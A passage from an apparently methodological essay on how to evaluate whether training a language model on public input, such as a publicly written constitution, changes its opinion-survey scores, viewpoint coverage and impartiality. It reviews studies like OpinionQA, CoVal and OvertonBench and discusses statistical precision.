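The finding that the public constitution did not change the model's political lean needs an error estimate as much as the drop does, because a weak test can miss a real change. In their post, Huang and colleagues called the liberal lean of both models small but statistically significant. They did not describe the test or give a margin of error for the change in lean.

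Kaplan reports null results as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the contrast between liberals and conservatives grew by 0.002 after training, with a standard error of 0.005, the interval would run from −0.006 to 0.010 and the bound would be ±0.010. The evaluator could then say that any change in the contrast was probably no larger than 0.010. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, left-leaning economics answers increased GPT-4.1's contrast between Democrats and Republicans by 0.025. A bound must be below 0.025, as this one is, to rule out a change that large.

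A model's political lean, the difference between its scores with liberals and with conservatives, may be easier to measure than its overall score. Refusals, certainty and format tend to move both scores in the same direction, so much of their effect cancels in the difference. This makes it more believable that the public constitution had little effect on the model's politics, though nobody has published a bound on that effect.

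### Repeating the experiment

Searches found no replication of the OpinionQA comparison from 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, Sana and colleagues used the 75 public principles to judge models trained on other data, but did not train a model on the principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, researchers had not yet investigated how far a constitutionally trained model follows a specific principle. The result is therefore still based on one pair of small models from 2023.

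Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's models are closed, as CIP's *Community Models* acknowledges. But the researchers published both constitutions, the votes and the code that turned the votes into principles. Anyone able to run constitutional training could repeat the comparison on an open model, although Huang and colleagues warn that the training was harder than they expected. Their early models answered "hey" with an apology for being harmful, until the researchers gave the harmlessness data less weight. A replication would have to choose such adjustments using the control and then apply them to both models, or the tuning itself could produce a difference.

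A replication with several runs and a third constitution would involve more than two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and clustered method to such cases and tests it on six models and 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, almost the same number of questions as in OpinionQA. Comparing every pair of models makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance, so the analysis has to correct for the number of comparisons as well as pair the questions.

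Two more of Kaplan's checks would suit this experiment. In a null test, the evaluator puts the full set of questions to the same model twice and confirms that the difference is close to zero. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of his models, and the 95% interval on his main measure excluded zero in only 2 of them, as chance would predict. He also trained models on mixtures ranging from no harmful advice to all harmful advice, to see whether the effect grew with the proportion. The equivalent here would be to replace a quarter, a half and then all of Anthropic's principles with public ones. A score that fell steadily as the share of public principles rose would be much stronger evidence than a single gap between two models.

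Many current models reason before they answer, which can hide the effects of training, a problem that did not exist in 2023. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice of which 75% was harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave the aligned answer to questions about its own self-interest 1.2 points less often than the control, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Reasoning could hide the effect of a public constitution in the same way, and an evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would report that the public's input had done nothing. Evaluators should therefore also test both the trained model and the control with reasoning off, where the model allows it.

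## What other kinds of training do to the scores

The model trained on a public constitution scored 2 to 3 points lower on OpinionQA than its control. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much other kinds of training change the scores. The obvious check is to train a model on survey answers. If that doesn't improve the scores, there is little reason to expect public input to change them, since it affects survey answers only indirectly.

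### Training on survey answers

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) trained open models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries. They used the first 163 questions and held back a later block of 61 and all the answers from eight African countries. The table gives the Wasserstein distance (lower is better) for one of their models, Qwen3-32B.

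| | New questions | New countries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Trained on answer shares | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Trained on shares, then on shifts between groups | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

The middle row uses the method of Suh and colleagues, which adjusts the probabilities of the option labels to match the survey shares. Huang, Li and Shao added a second stage because the shares for small groups are noisy. They compare pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as living in a town or in the countryside, and use all the available pairs to estimate how that trait shifts answers. If the median answer is typically one point higher in towns than in the countryside, they train the model to show a similar shift for small groups. The second stage improved all three models they tested, even though it assumes that each trait has much the same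 effect whatever a person's other traits are, which is often untrue.

So the scores change when a model learns from survey data, even on questions and countries left out of training. The researchers also tried a second task, in which the model learned from a sample of a few thousand people and had to reproduce the answers of everyone surveyed. Averaged over five surveys, Qwen3-32B's distance from the full survey fell from 0.942 to 0.103. Most of that drop came from the data rather than the model, because the sample's own shares were only 0.135 away from the full survey.

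Training also made the models much less sensitive to wording. Huang, Li and Shao had GPT-5 rephrase the prompts in four ways and compared the answers. On one European survey, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between answers to different phrasings fell from 0.0157 to 0.0006. If training removes a format effect, that effect will not cancel out when an evaluator compares the model with its control.

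These prompts described the people whose answers the model had to give, so they tested steering. Jo looked at default answers when he trained Llama 3.2 1B on the OpinionQA percentages. He also trained the model on one topic at a time, using Pew polls on eight topics such as religion, gender and COVID-19, and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination brought the model's answers closer to the public's. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which Jo attributes to the connections between those topics.

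Reduced certainty could explain much of this carryover between topics too, because a model that learns to spread its answers on religion will probably also spread them on gender. Comparing each topic-trained model with a copy of the original model whose answer probabilities have been flattened would show whether the training had also taught it something about opinion that applies to other topics.

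On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the survey-trained model became less certain and gave fewer correct answers in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted. He suspects that training on option letters interfered with the model's use of letters elsewhere. But its ordinary writing seemed unaffected. He sampled 100 responses to each of eight prompts, including requests for its views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no clear difference from the original model.

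This was an informal reading of one very small model's responses, but it suggests that a developer can bring a model's survey answers much closer to the public's without changing what users read, even on political topics. The reverse is also possible. When Jo trained the same model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model cut off about one story in three and told jokes without their punchlines.

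### Better scores without retraining

A team at the University of Texas got large improvements without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, they fitted a regression that takes the share a model gives to one option and predicts the share of people who chose it. They then rescaled the predictions for each question's options to sum to 100%. For example, if a model gives four options 60, 20, 20 and 0%, and the shares of people choosing them are 25, 50, 10 and 15%, the regression is fitted to the pairs 60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15.

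A correction fitted to human answer distributions raised the OpinionQA-style score by 16.3% on average across 15 models and three surveys. It helped in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and prompting method, although the match got worse for some demographic groups. Between one and ten human answer distributions were enough to fit a useful correction.

The regression doesn't take the question as input, so it can't learn what the public thinks about vaccines or taxes. It can learn only general rules, such as that shares above 60% are usually too high. In many cases it seems to have learned even less. The paper's main results include 15 corrected World Values Survey scores for prompts that named no group, one for each combination of five models and three ways of getting a distribution. Nine of the 15 are exactly 80.3, although those nine scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before correction.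 Most likely, the regression ignored the model's answers and gave every option the same share. A control corrected this way could serve as a baseline, just as a flattened one could.

### Ordinary preference tuning

Most developers tune their models on preferences unrelated to surveys. Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to compare models before and after such tuning, averaging over five prompts. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and those of people in three countries.

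| Model | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Tuning moved every model further from all three populations, which fits the gap between OpenAI's base and tuned models on OpinionQA. The tuned models also concentrated their answers on fewer options. The GPT-3 row is the least reliable, because Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the "before" model was the one OpenAI had tuned.

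Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, asked whether tuning favors some countries over others. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions answered in all seven of their chosen countries, and subtracted each model's similarity to another country from its similarity to the United States. Before tuning, Llama 2 7B was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The gap in favor of the United States grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China, but did not change significantly for Germany or Australia. The other model families showed similar trends.

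Durmus and colleagues seem to contradict this. They varied the amount of preference tuning in Anthropic's model and, to their surprise, found "no strong effects" on whose opinions its answers resembled. They report this only in a footnote, without figures, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

The three results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far a model is from each population, which can grow for every population at once. Ryan and colleagues measured whether that distance grows more for some countries than for others. In the table above, Llama 2 13B moved 0.16 away from both Americans and Germans, so its position relative to the two did not change. Durmus and colleagues also looked at relative position, but they compared smaller and larger amounts of tuning. If most of the shift happens early,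 more tuning would change little.

The shift that Ryan and colleagues found may have occurred partly because tuning made the model's answers less evenly spread. The base model may have matched Nigerians for the same reason that other models matched Mongolians, then lost that match after tuning.

### When a model acquires its opinions

Between pre-training and preference tuning, most developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through both kinds of tuning. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics at regular intervals, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the written responses as supporting, neutral or opposed.

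Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, instead raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points. Each shift matched the most common position in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

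Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the scores much less. One method did raise support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the changes minimal, but most shifts were smaller. The researchers found a plausible reason. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so the model couldn't learn a position from most pairs.

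The researchers tested this explanation by generating pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They then tuned Llama 3 3B on the same pairs with different algorithms, marking the supportive response as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in standard RLHF, left it unchanged. PPO's penalty for departing from the starting model probably prevented a change, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

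A developer training a model on public input could collect strongly held and clearly expressed preferences and still see no change in the model's opinions, possibly because of the algorithm or the strength of the penalty. Such a result would not show that the public's preferences were the same as the developer's.

### Feedback from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether it matters who gives the feedback. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in all. The researchers then tuned seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

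Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Feedback from liberals produced 4.9 points more emotional awareness than feedback from conservatives, and feedback from white raters produced 4.6 points more than feedback from Black raters. In each case, the group whose feedback had the larger effect had also judged the original responses more harshly.

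How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned models. Taking a majority vote on each response reduced it by 15.8 points, and using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. They may be right, but requiring agreement also threw away most of the data, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

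Tuning on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and tuning on liberal or white raters' emotional awareness ratings had none on toxicity. If a change in toxicity does not affect a closely related measure of the same responses, an evaluator has little reason to expect it to affect answers about gun laws. OpinionQA's questions on gender attitudes would be more likely to show an effect, since all the prompts concerned gender, but Ali and colleagues did not use opinion surveys.

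Feedback may also have no effect because the responses being compared express values that are too similar. Zhang and colleagues tested this using prompts from PRISM. An AI judge picked the response that best expressed a given kind of value, such as traditional or secular, from candidates produced either by ordinary sampling or by a model told to write four responses with diverse values. Models tuned on picks from the ordinary candidates beat the originals at expressing the chosen value only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With diverse candidates, the tuned models won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The prompts and the judge were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the candidates.

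The team's Community Alignment dataset applies this lesson to real people. It contains choices by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so a developer can see how opinions differ on the same choice. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that participants chose their own topics, which makes the conversations more natural but gives little information about disagreement over any one response.

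### Survey scores after training on diverse feedback

Searches found no OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA scores for a chat model trained on Community Alignment, PRISM or the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected. The closest result is from Oh and colleagues, who scored reward models. They started with a general reward model and trained a copy for each country on PRISM feedback from people there. They mainly kept comparisons where those people disagreed with the general model, and gave less weight to the sharpest disagreements, which might reflect errors or extreme views.

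| Similarity to GlobalOpinionQA answers | General reward model | Country's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Mexico | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 82.9 | 91.9 |
| Australia | 82.1 | 81.8 |

The gains in three countries are large, and the training data contained no survey answers, so this is the best available evidence that diverse feedback can change a survey score. But Oh and colleagues tested only the four countries where their method had best predicted PRISM preferences, and they don't report how close each model came to the other countries' answers. The gains for Chile, Mexico and Canada are also nearly equal, as one would expect if training had simply made the rewards more even.

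Making a reward model better reflect public opinion may not change the answers of the chatbot tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues put 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, to the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). Yet the chatbot ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these never came up during tuning, so the reward model could not influence the answers. Similarly, if a developer trained a reward model that reflects the public well but used it only on prompts about cooking and computer code, the chatbot's answers to opinion questions might barely change.

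### What a null result can mean

If an evaluator finds no difference in survey score between a model trained on public input and its control, the training may have had no effect. It may also have changed behavior that the survey questions don't cover, as the group feedback on toxicity probably did. Or the test may have been too imprecise to detect a change. Ali and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points by pooling seven models, and an evaluator with one trained model and one control could easily miss effects of that size.

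Two further measurements help to distinguish these explanations. The first is the distance between the two models' answers, calculated without using the public's answers. If 60% of the public says yes, a shift from 40% yes to 80% yes leaves the score unchanged, but this distance would show it. The second is a comparison of what the models write about the subjects the participants discussed.

| Explanation | Margin of error on the score | Distance between the models' answers | Written responses |
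|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Small | No larger than between two runs of the control | Alike |
| Effect outside the survey questions | Small | No larger than between two runs of the control | Different |
| Too little precision | Large | Uncertain | Alike or different |

An evaluator can check the test's precision by training another copy of the control on survey answers and testing it on questions left out of the training. Suppose this copy's score rises by 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.01, and the public-input model's score changes by 0.00 with the same margin. The test can evidently detect a change in survey answers, so any effect of the public input on the score is probably smaller than 0.01. If the margin were 0.05 for both, the test could still detect the effect of the survey training but would be too imprecise to show whether the public input had an effect of 0.02.

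If the evidence suggests that the public's input had no effect, the evaluator can look for where it was lost. The evaluator can check whether the candidate responses differed on the points that divide people, whether the reward model gave higher scores to the responses participants preferred, and whether the tuning prompts covered those subjects. Repeating the tuning with a weaker penalty would show whether the algorithm had kept the model from changing. For a public constitution, the evaluator can check whether the model that compares responses makes different choices under the public's principles than under the developer's. If it makes the same choices, the chatbot receives the same training signal under both constitutions.

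## Measuring what the public asked the model to do

Pollsters ask people what they think about abortion, taxes or the economy. People who give input for training a chatbot mostly say how it should behave, and often want it to be impartial. A model that follows their input can therefore get a lower opinion-survey score than one that doesn't.

### Opinions on an issue and wishes for a chatbot

A pollster would ask whether people support universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead collected people's views on what a chatbot should do when a user writes "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants wanted it to cite real trials of the policy, give arguments for and against, avoid hinting that poorer people are lazy, and discuss whether the payments discourage work. Supporters and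 opponents of the policy could both want all of this.

Suppose 60% of the public supports the policy and 40% opposes it. In both groups, 80% want the chatbot to set out both sides and 20% want it to take a position. The table compares two models on this question.

| Model | Survey score | People who wanted this behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a position, supporting the policy in 60 of 100 conversations | 1.00 | 20% |
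| Sets out both sides, but picks "support" 95% of the time if forced to choose | 0.65 | 80% |

Training the second model to behave like the first would raise its survey score by 0.35, but it would stop doing what most people asked. Training the first to behave like the second would lower the score. The researchers behind the public constitution gave roughly this explanation for their model's lower OpinionQA scores.

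Not everyone wants balance, though. When a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, the criteria people rated positively on average include both stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Evaluators therefore need to ask the public whether it wants impartiality on each subject instead of assuming that it does.

### Whether a model should match the public's shares

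Survey shares have the advantage of coming from outside the company that built the model. Pollsters choose the questions and the sample without knowing which model will be compared with the results. When a developer asks people about a chatbot's behavior, it usually chooses the prompts, the responses and the scoring method, and any of these choices can make its own model look better.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with survey shares can also reveal a slant that no single conversation would show. Suppose a chatbot gives its opinion when users ask for one, and takes the liberal side in 95 of every 100 conversations about taxes. Each reply may seem reasonable to its reader, even though the chatbot almost never says what half the country thinks. Asking people for principles might not uncover this slant, because liberals and conservatives can both endorse "be impartial" without noticing that the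 model isn't. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a collective constitution may be valuable without preserving the full distribution of disagreement. They recommend that developers who aim for consensus also report any change in how well the model covers people's views or how closely its answers match the share of people who hold each view.

The main difficulty with matching is that each user gets one reply, and a single opinion can't be 60% in favor and 40% against. The shares appear only across many users, so the opinion each user hears depends on chance. A user who hears the minority opinion can't know that the next person will hear the opposite. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can match a population well without giving any particular user an appropriate response.

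People may also not want an assistant to voice the majority's opinion, even when they share it. Surveys like Pew's don't record that preference, so a model can't satisfy it by matching their results.

For an assistant's ordinary replies, the objections to matching survey shares are stronger than the arguments for it. Those arguments support using the shares to check for a slant, which doesn't require the model to reproduce them. For a model trained to be impartial, the contrast between groups is a fairer test than the representativeness score, because declining to take sides should not move the model toward either party.

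### More views in each answer

Ordinary tuning already seems to reduce the variety between a model's answers while increasing the variety within each one. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its tuned chat version. They sampled five responses from each model to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects.

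The researchers measured variety by the share of distinct words in a pair of responses that appear in both, after removing common words and word endings. The share averaged 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, so the chat model's responses were more alike. GPT-4 then sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both sides.

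Suppose 60% of the public answers yes to one of these questions and 40% answers no. A base model that says yes three times and no twice matches the public perfectly. A chat model that sets out both sides all five times never picks an option, so its answers can't be compared with the public's shares, even though each user sees both views. This may partly explain why tuned models match surveys poorly.

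Lake and colleagues also checked what the chat model left out, using 50 open-ended questions such as requests for advice. When the base model's response contained information missing from the chat model's, the base model's response was usually unhelpful. They acknowledge that this check can't reveal views the base model never expressed.

The chat model's responses to the disputed questions were about 11 times as long as the base model's, which gave them more room for a second view and for words in common. Length can't fully explain the similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were about a quarter as long as the chat model's and even more alike, with a similarity score of 0.45. The results come from small models that are now old, and GPT-4 sorted the responses. Yes-or-no questions also make a response that gives "both" views seem to cover every view, when people may hold half a dozen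 distinct positions.

### Comparing people's rankings with a rulebook

A balanced answer is only an improvement if people want one. OpenAI asked people about this kind of preference in its 2025 collective alignment exercise. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each saw 5 to 20 prompts for which the best response is a matter of judgment. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

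Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A developer can use these results to see which rules to reconsider, which no survey score could show.

But the 80% describes the rulebook, not a chatbot's behavior. It would stay the same even if a model broke rules that everyone supports. To test a trained model, the evaluator would have to show people that model's responses.

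The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It might have agreed with people almost as often without the Spec. An evaluator could test this by having the same model rank the responses without it. If agreement fell only from 80% to 78%, the Spec would account for very little of the agreement. It would also help to know how often two participants agree, since a ranker can't agree with everyone when people disagree.

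An average of 80% could mean that everyone agrees with the ranker on four fifths of the comparisons, or that most people nearly always agree and a minority nearly always disagrees. OpenAI looked for preferences that people shared and left disagreement among participants for later research.

OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. A researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes, and a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. A public constitution could have the same weakness, because a developer may summarize the public's wishes incorrectly and then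 follow that summary faithfully.

### Scoring responses against the public's criteria

People's rankings show which response they prefer but not why. In the same study, after ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues turned these ratings into CoVal, a dataset with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A response's score on the full set is

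score = Σ r_i · n_i^(1/4) / (highest achievable total)

The sum runs over the criteria that the response meets, r_i is the average rating of criterion i, and n_i is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but the weight grows slowly with the number of raters. A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. One that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, almost as much, although nobody else saw it.

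The full set also contains contradictions. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include Islamic context. A smaller version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and a response's score is the share of these it meets. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. It therefore loses disagreement much as a constitution built from consensus does.

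To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these people, 297 had not taken part in the original study. In a pair of responses, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the scores matched that order for about 75% of the pairs.

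The two figures differ because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a score that ranks A higher matches the preferences of 60% of individuals, and no single score can do better on that pair. But the same score fully matches the group's overall preference. The 75% is therefore evidence that the criteria capture what a group prefers overall, but weak evidence about what any one user wants.

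Even the 75% may be too high. Each person in the follow-up ranked three responses: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. The second was therefore written to do well on the scores being tested. On the original study's four responses, the figure was 61% for the full set of criteria and 58% for the core set, even though those responses had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank, and the people ranking them had supplied the criteria.

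Deciding whether a response meets a criterion takes judgment too. In one example, a parent wants help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5 Chat meets this criterion in the published scores, but its response leaves the family's belief blank for the parent to fill in and encourages only kindness and respect. An evaluator who relied on that score would wrongly conclude that the model had taken a moral position.

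CoVal can still detect differences between models. An internal version of GPT-5 that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest of the five models tested, and the versions that reason before answering scored higher than their chat counterparts. However, these models differ greatly in training. When two responses had similar scores, the scores predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. Responses from a model trained on public input and from its control may often have scores that close.

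CoVal's main advantage is that an evaluator can examine what produced the total score. If a trained model gains 0.05, the evaluator can check whether it gave more evidence, presented more sides or merely wrote longer answers that met more criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn of the last possibility, since optimizing for the score could produce wordy responses that satisfy a checklist superficially.

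### Asking people whether a response represents them

A response can present both sides and still omit the view of the person reading it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values and everyday life. Its 1,208 participants matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, a participant wrote their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements.

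The researchers grouped people by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis, and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonBench score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, participants formed six groups. The response from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.33. One of those two groups included about 61% of participants, so the weighted figure was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

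The table gives average results, with the figures for models adjusted for how difficult each question was.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any model covers it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

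Seven of the eight models had lower weighted coverage than a response that satisfied only the largest group would have. Even together, the eight models left about 31% of the viewpoints uncovered, and an evaluator would not have learned either result from survey scores.

The choice of questions again affects the ranking. On political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. Even with this many participants, the 95% margin of error for DeepSeek V3's difference from the average was about 0.04, so an evaluation of this size could easily miss a small effect of public input.

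Some of the viewpoints belong to only one person. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 viewpoints and o4-mini covered 5, two and a half times as many. But their weighted scores were 0.820 and 0.869, a difference of about three people out of 60. Reporting only the unweighted score would greatly exaggerate how many more people o4-mini represented.

The threshold also differs from the researchers' definition, in which a response covers a viewpoint if most of the people who hold it feel represented. If five people share a view and rate a response 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, three of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so the viewpoint counts as uncovered. Lowering the threshold to as low as 3.6 left the top three models the same but changed the order of some others.

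OvertonBench doesn't check validity, so a model could improve its score by listing every possible position, including ones that nobody holds. Coverage also differs from impartiality. Across seven models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and political neutrality, as rated by people in an earlier study. They suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while representing few people. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a public that asks for impartiality might get a model with lower coverage, and the evaluator would need to know whether people had wanted impartiality or coverage.

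### When a model does the judging

Repeating a study of 1,208 people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. They gave it each participant's written input and ratings of other responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70-point error from averaging the participant's other ratings.

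The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between coverage based on human ratings and coverage based on the judge's. That figure is misleadingly high because they replaced only one of the eight models' human ratings at a time, so most of each ranking could hardly change. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's figures, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first by the judge's ratings (0.329) but second to last by the human ratings (0.226). An error of 0.10 would be larger than most differences between a trained model and its control.

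Developers can also train a model to do well on coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded models for responses that matched a reference list of perspectives. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when prompted to give several perspectives and 0.428 after training, without such a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged these responses, so the scores aren't comparable with those the eight models received from human raters, which were all below 0.428.

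Part of the reward was for distinct perspectives. When Fu and colleagues trained a smaller model without that part, its responses kept getting longer and repeated more, but didn't cover more of the reference list. A language model wrote the perspectives that the list was drawn from, and people reviewed them. A model could therefore cover more of the list without learning anything from the public, just as flattening a model's probabilities can raise its survey score.

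Checking validity as well as coverage would help, and *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, measures both. But DOCKET relies on Llama 3.3 70B to extract the arguments and decide which ones match. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a similar dependence in PluralEval, a benchmark that compares responses with opinions from crowd discussions. If the judging model fails to recognize an unfamiliar argument, the model being tested gets no credit for including it, and this probably does the most harm to groups whose views are least familiar.

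*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses clustering algorithms to find the perspectives in book reviews, then calculates both coverage and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same texts. Using both measures on a trained model and its control would show whether training had widened the range of views while moving their shares away from the public's.

### Putting the question to people

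None of these studies compares a model trained on public input with its control. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether Collective Constitutional AI improves the representation of viewpoints. The evaluator could compare the two models by showing people their responses to the same prompts, in random order and without naming the models, and asking which response better follows a principle the public requested.

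The question put to evaluators should name the principle being tested. "Which response is more impartial?" tests whether the model learned impartiality, while answers to "Which do you prefer?" also depend on length, tone and general helpfulness. For political subjects, the prompts should come in matched pairs, such as requests for the best case for and against gun control, because a model can treat one side more fairly than the other.

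If the public input had no effect on impartiality, people should choose the trained model's response about half the time. Detecting a 55–45 preference takes 784 comparisons, and detecting 52–48 takes 4,900, using the same calculation as for survey questions but with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each choice. These figures assume independent judgments. If each person judges 20 pairs, the evaluator needs more comparisons and should group the judgments by person when calculating the margin of error. The evaluator should also use many different prompts.

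The judges should include both the people who gave the input and a new sample of the same public, as in the CoVal follow-up. The original participants can say whether the developer understood them, and the new sample shows whether other people see the change too.

A model judge could extend the test to more prompts once the evaluator has compared its judgments of these two models with people's. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because it can hide a bias toward one model's style. If that bias is 3 points and the training effect is 2 points, the judge's scores could show an improvement where people see a decline.
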